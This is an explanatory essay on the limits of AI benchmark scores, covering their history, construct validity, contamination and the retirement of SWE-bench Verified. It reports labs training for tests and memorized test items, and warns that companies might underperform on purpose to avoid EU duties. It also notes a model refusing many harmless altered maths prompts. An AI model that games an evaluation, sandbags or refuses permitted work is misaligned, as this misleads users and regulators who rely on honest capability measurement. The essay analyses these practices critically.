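# The limits of a single benchmark score for AI capability, and how AI companies use benchmarks as marketing

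## What a benchmark score is and why AI companies publish it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. People use benchmarks to compare AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems or repairs to real software, and the score is usually a percentage.

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of such percentages alongside those of its rivals. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, calls benchmarks central to the release and marketing of new models. By one estimate in the review, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single test, ARC-AGI. Such spending makes commercial sense because buyers cannot tell how good a model is by looking at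 it, and a score on a test that somebody else wrote is about the quickest evidence a company can offer.

### From one task to a headline

Cognition, the company behind the coding assistant Devin, published the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It is a convenient example because its scores can already be traced from a single task to press coverage.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter an open-source software project) wrote the tasks, or items, for the first version. They took the items from projects they run and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also specified what a change would need before they would accept it. The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), draws on more projects and has larger tasks, with reference solutions that alter 67%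 more files than those in version 1.1.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program unaided. It needs a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits a tester uses to run it on a benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, publishes its settings. Its test of office work gives a model up to 500 turns per task and a tool for running commands on a computer with no internet connection, while another of its tests allows up to 50 turns. Changing these limits can change the score even when the model is the same.

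Then a grader marks the work. For a multiple-choice question, a few lines of code that pick out the chosen letter will do. FrontierCode needs more: automatic tests, plus a rubric (a list of criteria with weights) that a second language model helps to apply. Some criteria are blockers, faults for which a maintainer would refuse the change outright, and a solution with even one of them gets zero. In simplified form, the mark for one attempt is

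mark = b × (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

where b is 1 if the solution clears every blocker and 0 if it does not. The benchmark score is the average of these marks. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 132 tasks three times, so its figure averages 396 marks. Many other benchmarks have only right and wrong answers. For those, testers often report "pass@1", which is the same kind of average with every mark either 1 or 0.

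Two models can get the same average score in different ways. Suppose one model does 49 tasks in 100 perfectly and hits a blocker on the other 51. A second model clears the blockers on 70 tasks but meets only 70% of the weighted criteria on each. Both score 49%. Someone who wants finished code would probably choose the first, and someone who expects to revise the code anyway might choose the second. Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of solutions that clear every blocker. The two models would have pass rates of 49% and 70%, but launch coverage rarely has room for both the average score and the pass rate.

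AI companies then publish the average in a table when they launch a model. In Cognition's first results for FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Two weeks later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new Fable model, the highest score in its comparison. Outside organizations may then combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, called an index, and rank models by it on a public leaderboard. FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. A single task, which took its maintainer a week of work, makes up about 0.1% of the index.

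The last step is the headline. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), an article on the technology site VentureBeat, reported "record-high benchmarks" less than an hour after Anthropic's announcement. Anyone without early access had little time to check the figures before it appeared.

### How benchmarks gained their authority

AI researchers worked without benchmark scores for about three decades. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave large grants to a few eminent researchers and asked for little in return. In the 1980s, its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when the researchers gave talks.

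Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that it attracted money the way schemes for turning water into gasoline do, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." The linguist Liberman (2015) reports in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* that American research funding for speech recognition and machine translation stopped entirely from 1975 to 1986.

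DARPA came back with a contest that addressed Pierce's complaint. Every team got the same training recordings, a published definition of the task and the scoring software. A neutral government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, held back separate recordings for the test. The score was the share of words a system transcribed correctly, and teams had to reveal their methods and results to one another.

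The first round, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University brought a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN brought a statistical model that learned from examples which words were most probable. Theory-minded linguists had called the statistical approach "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then beat the rules decisively the next year, when the organisers invited five more teams. Counting correct words was a crude measure, because getting the key word of a sentence wrong lowered the score no more than dropping an "of". Koch and Peterson stress that the count still settled a dispute that years of argument had not.

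Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks. The article also starts its history with the 1987 contest, but in its account the rule-based system's poor showing helped bring on an "AI winter", a long period without interest or money. Koch and Peterson place the start of the winter before the contest, and Liberman credits the new method with restoring funding. That order fits the funding dates better than Quanta's.

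The second landmark in Quanta Magazine's account is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt points to evidence that benchmark rankings stayed reliable even though researchers tuned their systems against the same public test images for years. Statistics textbooks advise keeping test data hidden because this kind of tuning can make results unreliable. To test the rankings, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, matching ImageNet's size but otherwise making it as different as they could. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models finished in the same order. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one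 dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, so on this evidence the order of the models deserves more trust than the percentages. Hardt doubts that the order is still as stable for language models, because outsiders no longer know what data each model trained on.

That record makes a serious case for benchmarks, which also have practical advantages. They are cheap enough for developers to run throughout a model's development. Liberman recalls that researchers who had objected to tests twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Public data and a public scoring rule also let outsiders repeat a comparison. Rivals who don't trust each other can both accept a count of correct answers if someone neutral does the counting.

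The table of scores a company publishes when it launches a model preserves only part of this arrangement. In 1987 a government agency supplied the scoring software and withheld the test recordings, and every team explained its methods. Today a company can run the test on its own model, choose the harness, and keep its training data secret. Testers such as Artificial Analysis restore some of the earlier controls. The firm runs all models under the same conditions and publishes its prompts and grading criteria.

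### Who relies on the scores

Software developers are the most direct users, since they have to pick a model to build on. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in August, it described the number as a metric for developers. Some developers do judge models by it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had scored 52 on the index, one point behind a model with 753 billion. Based on that one score, he called Qwen "a truly astonishing model", which is a reasonable first reaction.

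Businesses that buy AI models see the scores together with the price. Franzen presented Anthropic's new records alongside a 20% price cut and addressed both to "enterprises and developers". Hardt observes that chief executives also recite their companies' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. He recalls a surprise result on reasoning benchmarks that shook stock markets around the world.

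The European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks among the tools for deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a class whose developers have extra duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which benchmarks can be used to help judge. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model by decision, using criteria that include its benchmark results, size and number of users, according to the copy of Annex XIII on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*.

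None of these provisions specifies which benchmarks to use. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scores from a varied set of existing tests into one weighted measure and comparing the result with a threshold based on a reference model. It also calls for a revision every six months, because the field moves fast, and for safeguards against companies that underperform on purpose. A company that wants the highest possible score in its launch table may want a lower one when the score decides its legal duties.

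The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Martino Lena objects that the companies still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose those choices.

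### The assumptions behind a higher number

All these readers infer that the model with the higher score is more capable. Results that Cognition published for six models, including its own coding model SWE-2, on two versions of its FrontierCode benchmark give a reason to be careful with that inference. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition's launch announcement in September, had opened with the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, which put it third of the six. On FrontierCode 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and came last, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. The older version may have overstated SWE-2's ability, or the newer one may require something that SWE-2 lacks, but the two scores are not enough to tell which.

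Small differences matter more as the leaders draw together, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the gap between the top models shrinking. For a higher number to mean a more capable model, quite a lot has to be true:

1. The test measures the ability in its name, which researchers call construct validity.
2. The model earned its score through that ability, and not because its developers trained it on the test's items or on close imitations of them.
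3. The gap is too large to be luck, and both models ran with comparable harnesses.
4. The company did not pick out the benchmarks that favoured it, and the version of the model it tested is the one it sells.
5. If the number is an index, its weights suit the reader's purpose.
6. A model that is better at some kinds of task tends to be better at the others too, so that one number can stand for all of them.
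7. People who give both models real work notice the difference.

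## Checking what a test measures

Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Researchers then noticed that most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The model had learned to spot the drain. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The original score was a correct count of right answers, but it overstated the model's ability to diagnose a collapsed lung.

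That score lacked construct validity, meaning it did not reflect the ability the test was named after. Researchers call abilities such as "diagnostic skill" and "reasoning" constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so people infer them from a set of answers, usually in more than one step.

### From right answers to general ability

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. If a model gets 90% of them right, a reader might conclude that it did well on these questions, that it can answer graduate-level science questions, or that it is good at reasoning in general. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses GPQA to show how much more evidence each broader claim needs.

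We can observe that the model answered these questions correctly, and there is little to dispute apart from errors in the answer key. To conclude that it can answer graduate-level science questions more generally, a reader needs to know that the items cover the three subjects properly and that the model also does well on new questions in other formats. Expert authors help with coverage, though they may have missed whole subfields. A claim about general reasoning needs much more evidence. The model would have to do well on other reasoning tests, including some that look nothing like a science exam, and someone would have to rule out that it mostly remembers a lot of science.

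A test that fails at the last step can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that accuracy on olympiad problems might predict accuracy on textbook linear algebra very well, even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### Five kinds of evidence

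Psychologists have names for the different kinds of evidence, and AI researchers have borrowed them.

Face validity means that a test appears to measure what it is meant to measure. The bar exam looks like a test of legal skill, so a model that passes it seems able to do a lawyer's work. Eriksson and colleagues cite the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who object that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, and that professional exams overemphasise what language models are good at. Face validity is the weakest of the five kinds of validity, and it is often the only kind that the benchmark results in a model's launch announcement have.

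A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the ability being tested. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, is a popular source of benchmark items. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that a benchmark made of such problems cannot predict how a model will cope with larger numbers.

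Two tests of the same ability should also rank models in roughly the same order, a property called convergent validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly agreed with one another, but safety tests often did not. The correlation between rankings from two tests of bias, or two tests of refusing harmful requests, was frequently close to zero or negative. Some of these tests may be bad, or "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things.

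Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that tests of different abilities should give different rankings. The capability tests did worse here. Desai and colleagues found that the rankings from reasoning tests agreed with those from knowledge tests about as well as with each other. They also examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One of its items mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result in the launch material for commercial models, so a company may be presenting what is partly a reasoning score as evidence of fairness.

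The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues did not control for the general ability that raises some models' scores on nearly every test, so reasoning and knowledge could be separate abilities that tend to improve together, just as height and vocabulary both increase as children grow. Their method can detect large differences. It clearly separated tests of refusing harmful requests from tests of accepting harmless ones, because models that were good at the first tended to be bad at the second.

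Criterion validity is how well a test's scores agree with an outcome outside the test. For GPQA, a researcher could check whether models with higher scores also do better on the exams that doctoral students take. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such check in the paper that introduced GPQA. That paper did compare models with human experts, which is a start.

### Whether a finite test can be general

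*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can support a claim of general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through a Tall Hall and a Carrot Room, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

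Researchers treated high scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of nine language tests) as progress towards seeing, or understanding language, in general. Raji and colleagues object that every dataset is finite and made by particular people in a particular setting. General ability has no boundary, so nobody can specify what a fair selection from it would be, and adding more tests doesn't solve this. In practice, benchmark makers use "samples of convenience", meaning whatever they have to hand. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but call the general-purpose label "dangerous and deceptive". They want people to use each benchmark for the specific task it contains, and to study a model's errors as well as its score.

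A finite test can support estimates about a much larger set. Pollsters can make decent estimates for a country of millions from a thousand voters because they know roughly who the voters are and can sample them at random. Benchmark makers have no list of all intellectual tasks to sample from, so the objection that holds up is about how they choose their items, not that the number of items is finite.

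Would more tests help? Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, thinks so. A single mathematics benchmark may have faults, he argues, but there are many of them, and their separate faults should average out. How far that works depends on whether the faults really are separate. Suppose each test has an error of typical size u that is its own, and an error of typical size s that it shares with all the others. Then, for n tests,

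typical error of the average = √(s² + u²/n)

If the error specific to each test (u) is 6 points and the error shared by all the tests (s) is 3 points, one test is off by about 6.7 points and the average of nine tests is off by about 3.6. Adding more tests can't bring the error of the average below 3 points.

Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same answer format tended to rank models alike. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as testing the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). If most tests in a collection are multiple-choice, averaging their scores will not remove any effect that format has on them.

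A general claim can also face a direct test, which is to predict scores on benchmarks that played no part in making it. Kearns estimated models' capabilities from some tasks on a public leaderboard and used them to predict results on tasks he had held back, with smaller errors than an existing method. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations with scores on all of twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of tools. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.79. That would be very odd if each benchmark measured nothing beyond its own items. (Whether a single number captures the common part is a separate matter, which needs factor analysis.)

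Raji and colleagues are right to criticize claims to have measured general ability outright, and broad claims based on two or three hand-picked tests. Their argument does not refute the more modest claim that a model will probably do well on further tests of the kind researchers tend to build. The AI Act's phrase "strong predictors of generality" comes close to this claim. But the evidence supports the prediction only for work that resembles existing tests, which leaves out a lot of work.

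### How often benchmark makers check

Weak construct validity is one of nine groups of problems in the review by Eriksson and colleagues. The others are poor documentation of data, neglect of the social setting, a narrow range of tests (mostly English text), commercial motives, gaming, benchmarks that become standard through citation more than merit, saturation (leading models score too high for the test to separate them), and risks that nobody has thought to test for. One study in the review compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI. There were no benchmarks for the tasks they most urgently wanted help with.

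Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected papers whose main purpose was criticism, so their review shows the range of complaints but not how common the faults are. Bean and colleagues are the better source for that. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and searched for those that mention benchmarks and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out papers that did not fit. A team of 29 experts read the remaining 522, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

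Of the papers in the sample, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had either no definition or a disputed one. For example, people use the word "reasoning" in several ways, and it was the most common subject in the sample, at 18.5%.

Reuse was also common, with 42.6% taking items from existing benchmarks and 38.2% from human exams or other existing sources. (Elsewhere the paper gives 38.2% for benchmarks and exams together, which cannot be right if benchmarks alone account for 42.6%.) Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

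These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, such as Cognition's FrontierCode. And a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Still, if nearly half of peer-reviewed benchmark papers offer no evidence of validity, a reader should not assume that anyone has checked whether a given benchmark is valid.

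Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out, and measure the parts separately.
2. Measure only that. If the answers need a strict format, test separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, for example by random sampling.
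4. Disclose any reuse of older data, and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination (benchmark items or answers in a model's training data) by checking for it and holding some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

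Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems that its makers recommended for probing "informal reasoning". It does fairly well. The makers wrote new problems, had people check them, and reported results over several runs. They did not analyse errors or hold questions back, and contamination has probably pushed scores up over the years. The makers also gave their own model a calculator, which other testers may leave out. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want a clearer account of how solving such problems relates to logical reasoning.

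### Does a high AIME score show reasoning?

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 95% on AIME and lists the result under "reasoning". Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the usual grader checks only that number. Several explanations fit the score, and they predict different results if a tester changes the test.

| Explanation of the high score | What to change | What happens if it is right |
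|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the problems | The numbers, or the whole contest for a newer one | The score falls, and old answers may reappear |
| The model depends on familiar wording | The wording or layout, but not the mathematics | The score falls |
| The model gets right answers from bad arguments | The grading, to cover full solutions | Right answers earn few marks |
| The model is good at contest mathematics only | The subject | Other scores stay flat or fall |
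| The model reasons well in general | Any of these | The results hold up |

Changing the numbers in test problems has given mixed results. In *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), most models solved about 95% of the original GSM8K problems, and nearly all lost around 10% when only the values changed. In *GeoLaux* (2025), the same kind of change to 159 geometry problems made no significant difference. A lower score does not prove that a model had memorized the originals, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, especially if the old ones were chosen for an exam without calculators. Giving the old answer to the new problem is stronger evidence of memorization, and in *GeoLaux* models almost never did this. Newly released contests avoid this difficulty. On those in *MathArena* (2025), the best models of the time often beat the top 1% of human contestants, so memorizing particular problems cannot fully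 explain their performance.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of wording by altering AIME problems in 13 ways, such as spelling words backwards or alternating the words of two problems. Each prompt included instructions for undoing the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 still did well. Five models with openly available weights did worse, and the score of the worst-affected model fell by 54% on average. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

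The models that did worse might have failed at the unscrambling rather than the mathematics, so Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and graded only the last. The open models still lost accuracy, so a score from problems given one at a time overstates what they can do in a long session.

Models once scored much lower when graded on whole solutions. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts marked models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. No model got more than 30%, and most got less than 5%, although leading models at the time matched top human contestants on AIME, which grades only final answers. Models have since become much better at proofs. By early 2026, newer models tested in *QEDBENCH* (2026) scored close to full marks on university topics where problems can be solved by a standard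 method. Their results still varied widely between neighbouring branches of discrete mathematics, which is evidence against treating mathematical reasoning as a single skill.

On harder problems, a model may also succeed by finding a published argument. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports on a trial in which paid experts graded AI answers, and notes that the models were particularly good at finding obscure references. Finding existing work is a valuable skill, but it differs from working out an argument, and a tester who wants to tell the two apart has to check where the key steps came from.

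The skill may still be real but narrow. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. To find out why, they trained two versions of one base model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions and rewarded the other whenever its final answer was right.

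On four mathematics benchmarks, the base model averaged 27.7%, the version trained by imitation 49.8%, and the version trained with rewards 53.8%. Huan and colleagues then gave all three models tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. On these, the base model averaged 45.7%, the version trained by imitation 21.1%, and the version trained with rewards 53.2%. A buyer who saw only the mathematics scores would have thought the two trained versions were nearly the same.

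## Checking whether a model was trained for the test

A lab selling to that buyer would have had little reason to prefer the version that was better at conversation. Many customers see little besides the score, so they can reward little else. A lab can raise a score in many ways, some of which do little to improve the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Why competition favours the score

The standard warning is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down once a government used them to steer the economy. Most people now quote a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording leaves out why measures fail this way and how much harm to expect.

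*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A bonus for a measured task makes the employee work harder on it, and takes some of that effort away from the unmeasured tasks. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results will spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if one task can be measured well and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus for it.

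Buyers of AI models can't pay a fixed wage. They pick a model, and if they see only scores, the lab with the higher score gets the business. Suppose two rival labs each have 100 units of effort. A lab puts a units into general ability and the remaining p units into preparation that helps only on the test, with diminishing returns to both:

ability = 6√a

score = 6√a + 3√p

A lab that puts all its resources into ability produces a model with an ability of 60 and a score of 60. If a rival moves 20 units of its resources to test preparation, its model scores 67 with an ability of 54, and customers choose the worse model. The first lab then has to do the same. Both models now score 67, so neither lab has gained on the other, and every customer has a worse model than before.

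This argument depends heavily on my assumption that preparation is worthless outside the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result similarly assumes that the tasks compete for effort. If work on the measured task makes the others easier, rewarding that work helps with all of them.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* is a rare direct test of how much carries over.

In this 2025 study, done partly at Apple, researchers ranked web text by how closely it resembled practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the closest 10%. They compared it with a model trained on text chosen by an existing quality filter, and with one trained on text matched to 39 other benchmarks.

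| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Existing quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Resemblance to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The model trained for the ten benchmarks would have ranked first in a launch table of those ten, but it came last on the other 39. Training for a single benchmark had a harsher effect. In a smaller run, a model trained for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scored 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, while a model trained for MMLU scored 53.0%.

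The comparison on the 39 tests is imperfect because the quality filter's makers chose it by trying alternatives against benchmarks, so its score of 46.3 may partly reflect a milder form of targeting benchmarks. In the bottom row, the model trained on text matched to 39 varied tests did about as well as the quality filter on ten tests it had not targeted. Targeting up to five benchmarks did little to improve performance on those ten, but each benchmark added after that tended to help. A lab that optimises for many different tests may therefore end up with a broadly capable model.

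### From practice to cheating

Training for the test means choosing training data or methods because they raise a benchmark score. That covers everything from ordinary engineering to fraud.

| Practice | Example | Where the gain should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Practising the skill | Training on more mathematics to get better at mathematics | On any fair test of the skill, and in use |
| Buying data shaped like the test | Paying programmers to write tasks that resemble a coding benchmark's | On similar tasks, and perhaps on others |
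| Tuning on the format | Adding multiple-choice questions to the training text | On tests with that format |
| Accidental contamination | Collecting web pages that happen to contain the items | On the leaked items, and perhaps on close relatives |
| Training on the items | Adding the test's questions and answers on purpose | On those items |

Developers openly describe some of the milder practices. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) collects examples from technical reports. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training data to look more like question answering, and the Gemma and Llama 3 developers chose their data mixes after extensive trials on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. A model that has only learned to predict the next word still has to learn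 to answer questions, which users want it to do.

Only the practice in the last row is deceptive in itself. Accidental contamination becomes deceptive when a company knowingly publishes the affected score without a warning. But an honest practice can distort a comparison more than slight contamination does, so a buyer who checks only for cheating will miss much of the distortion.

### Ways to detect it, and what they miss

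A developer can search its own training data for the test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and reworded versions of the same task. Outsiders can't run this search without the training data. In *Position* (2025), Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that developers should publish how much their training data overlaps with the test items, and report that there are no public figures for most models.

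A search for matching wording also misses paraphrases. *Soft Contamination* examines training examples that match a test item in content but share no phrases with it. These may also help a model with other items of the same type. Paraphrases are common in modern training data because developers use language models to rewrite web text. One of the two data collections in the Apple-linked study contained 1.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of rewritten text. The researchers did not try to remove test items from it because matching could not find them. In the other collection, removing matches changed the average score by only 0.2 points. The gain from targeted data did not depend on leaked items, so a search that finds no matches does not rule out training for the test.

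Outsiders can write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks and became GSM1k.

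The comparison works only if the new test, GSM1k, is as hard as the old one, GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two old models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

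Some newer models were up to 8% less accurate on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8K. Accuracy fell for almost every size of Phi and Mistral model. It also fell for several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of gaming. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, but this explained only about a third of the variation. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of mid-2024 barely dropped. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had real ability, though contamination had inflated its GSM8K score.

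GSM1k could expose models that had memorised GSM8K's items, but not models trained on 100,000 similar word problems, because that training would help on both tests. A test also stays fresh only while its questions are private, but Zhang and colleagues had to send theirs to AI companies to test the companies' models.

An easier check is to compare a model's scores on test items published before and after its training data ends. A sudden drop on the later items suggests contamination, but those items may simply be harder. The tester also has to know when the training data ends and find newer items for each new model.

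A tester can also ask the model to recite an item or its answer. A word-for-word recitation is strong evidence that the model has seen the text. Failure to recite proves little, because a model can learn from an item without being able to reproduce it. The tester also can't determine from a recitation how much the exposure raised the model's score.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding score in launch announcements for about 18 months. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used reports of real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code without seeing the tests. It passes if the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 items, with three engineers on each. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 approved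 items as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score that February and urged other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 items that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

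They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 items, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details the description never mentioned. One item's tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair fails if it uses another name. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check that three faults are repaired. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

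OpenAI chose items that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed items are 16% of the 500. If no model can solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, and the record was already close to that.

Some models did have inside information about the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

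OpenAI then looked for signs that its own and its rivals' models had memorized the test items. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix for each item, and up to 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one exact fix from a fragment of the item's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only an item's identification number to give details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

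This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the items. OpenAI published examples but no count, so nobody can work out from them how much of each model's score came from memory. The examples also don't show that anyone cheated, since the projects are public and many developers train on public code. Having seen the items helped more because the tests were flawed. To pass this one, a model has to remember that the original programmer chose the name get_annotation, which would earn no credit on a fair test.

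### The same trouble with SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark comes from the data company Scale AI and has 731 public items in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced an entire fix.

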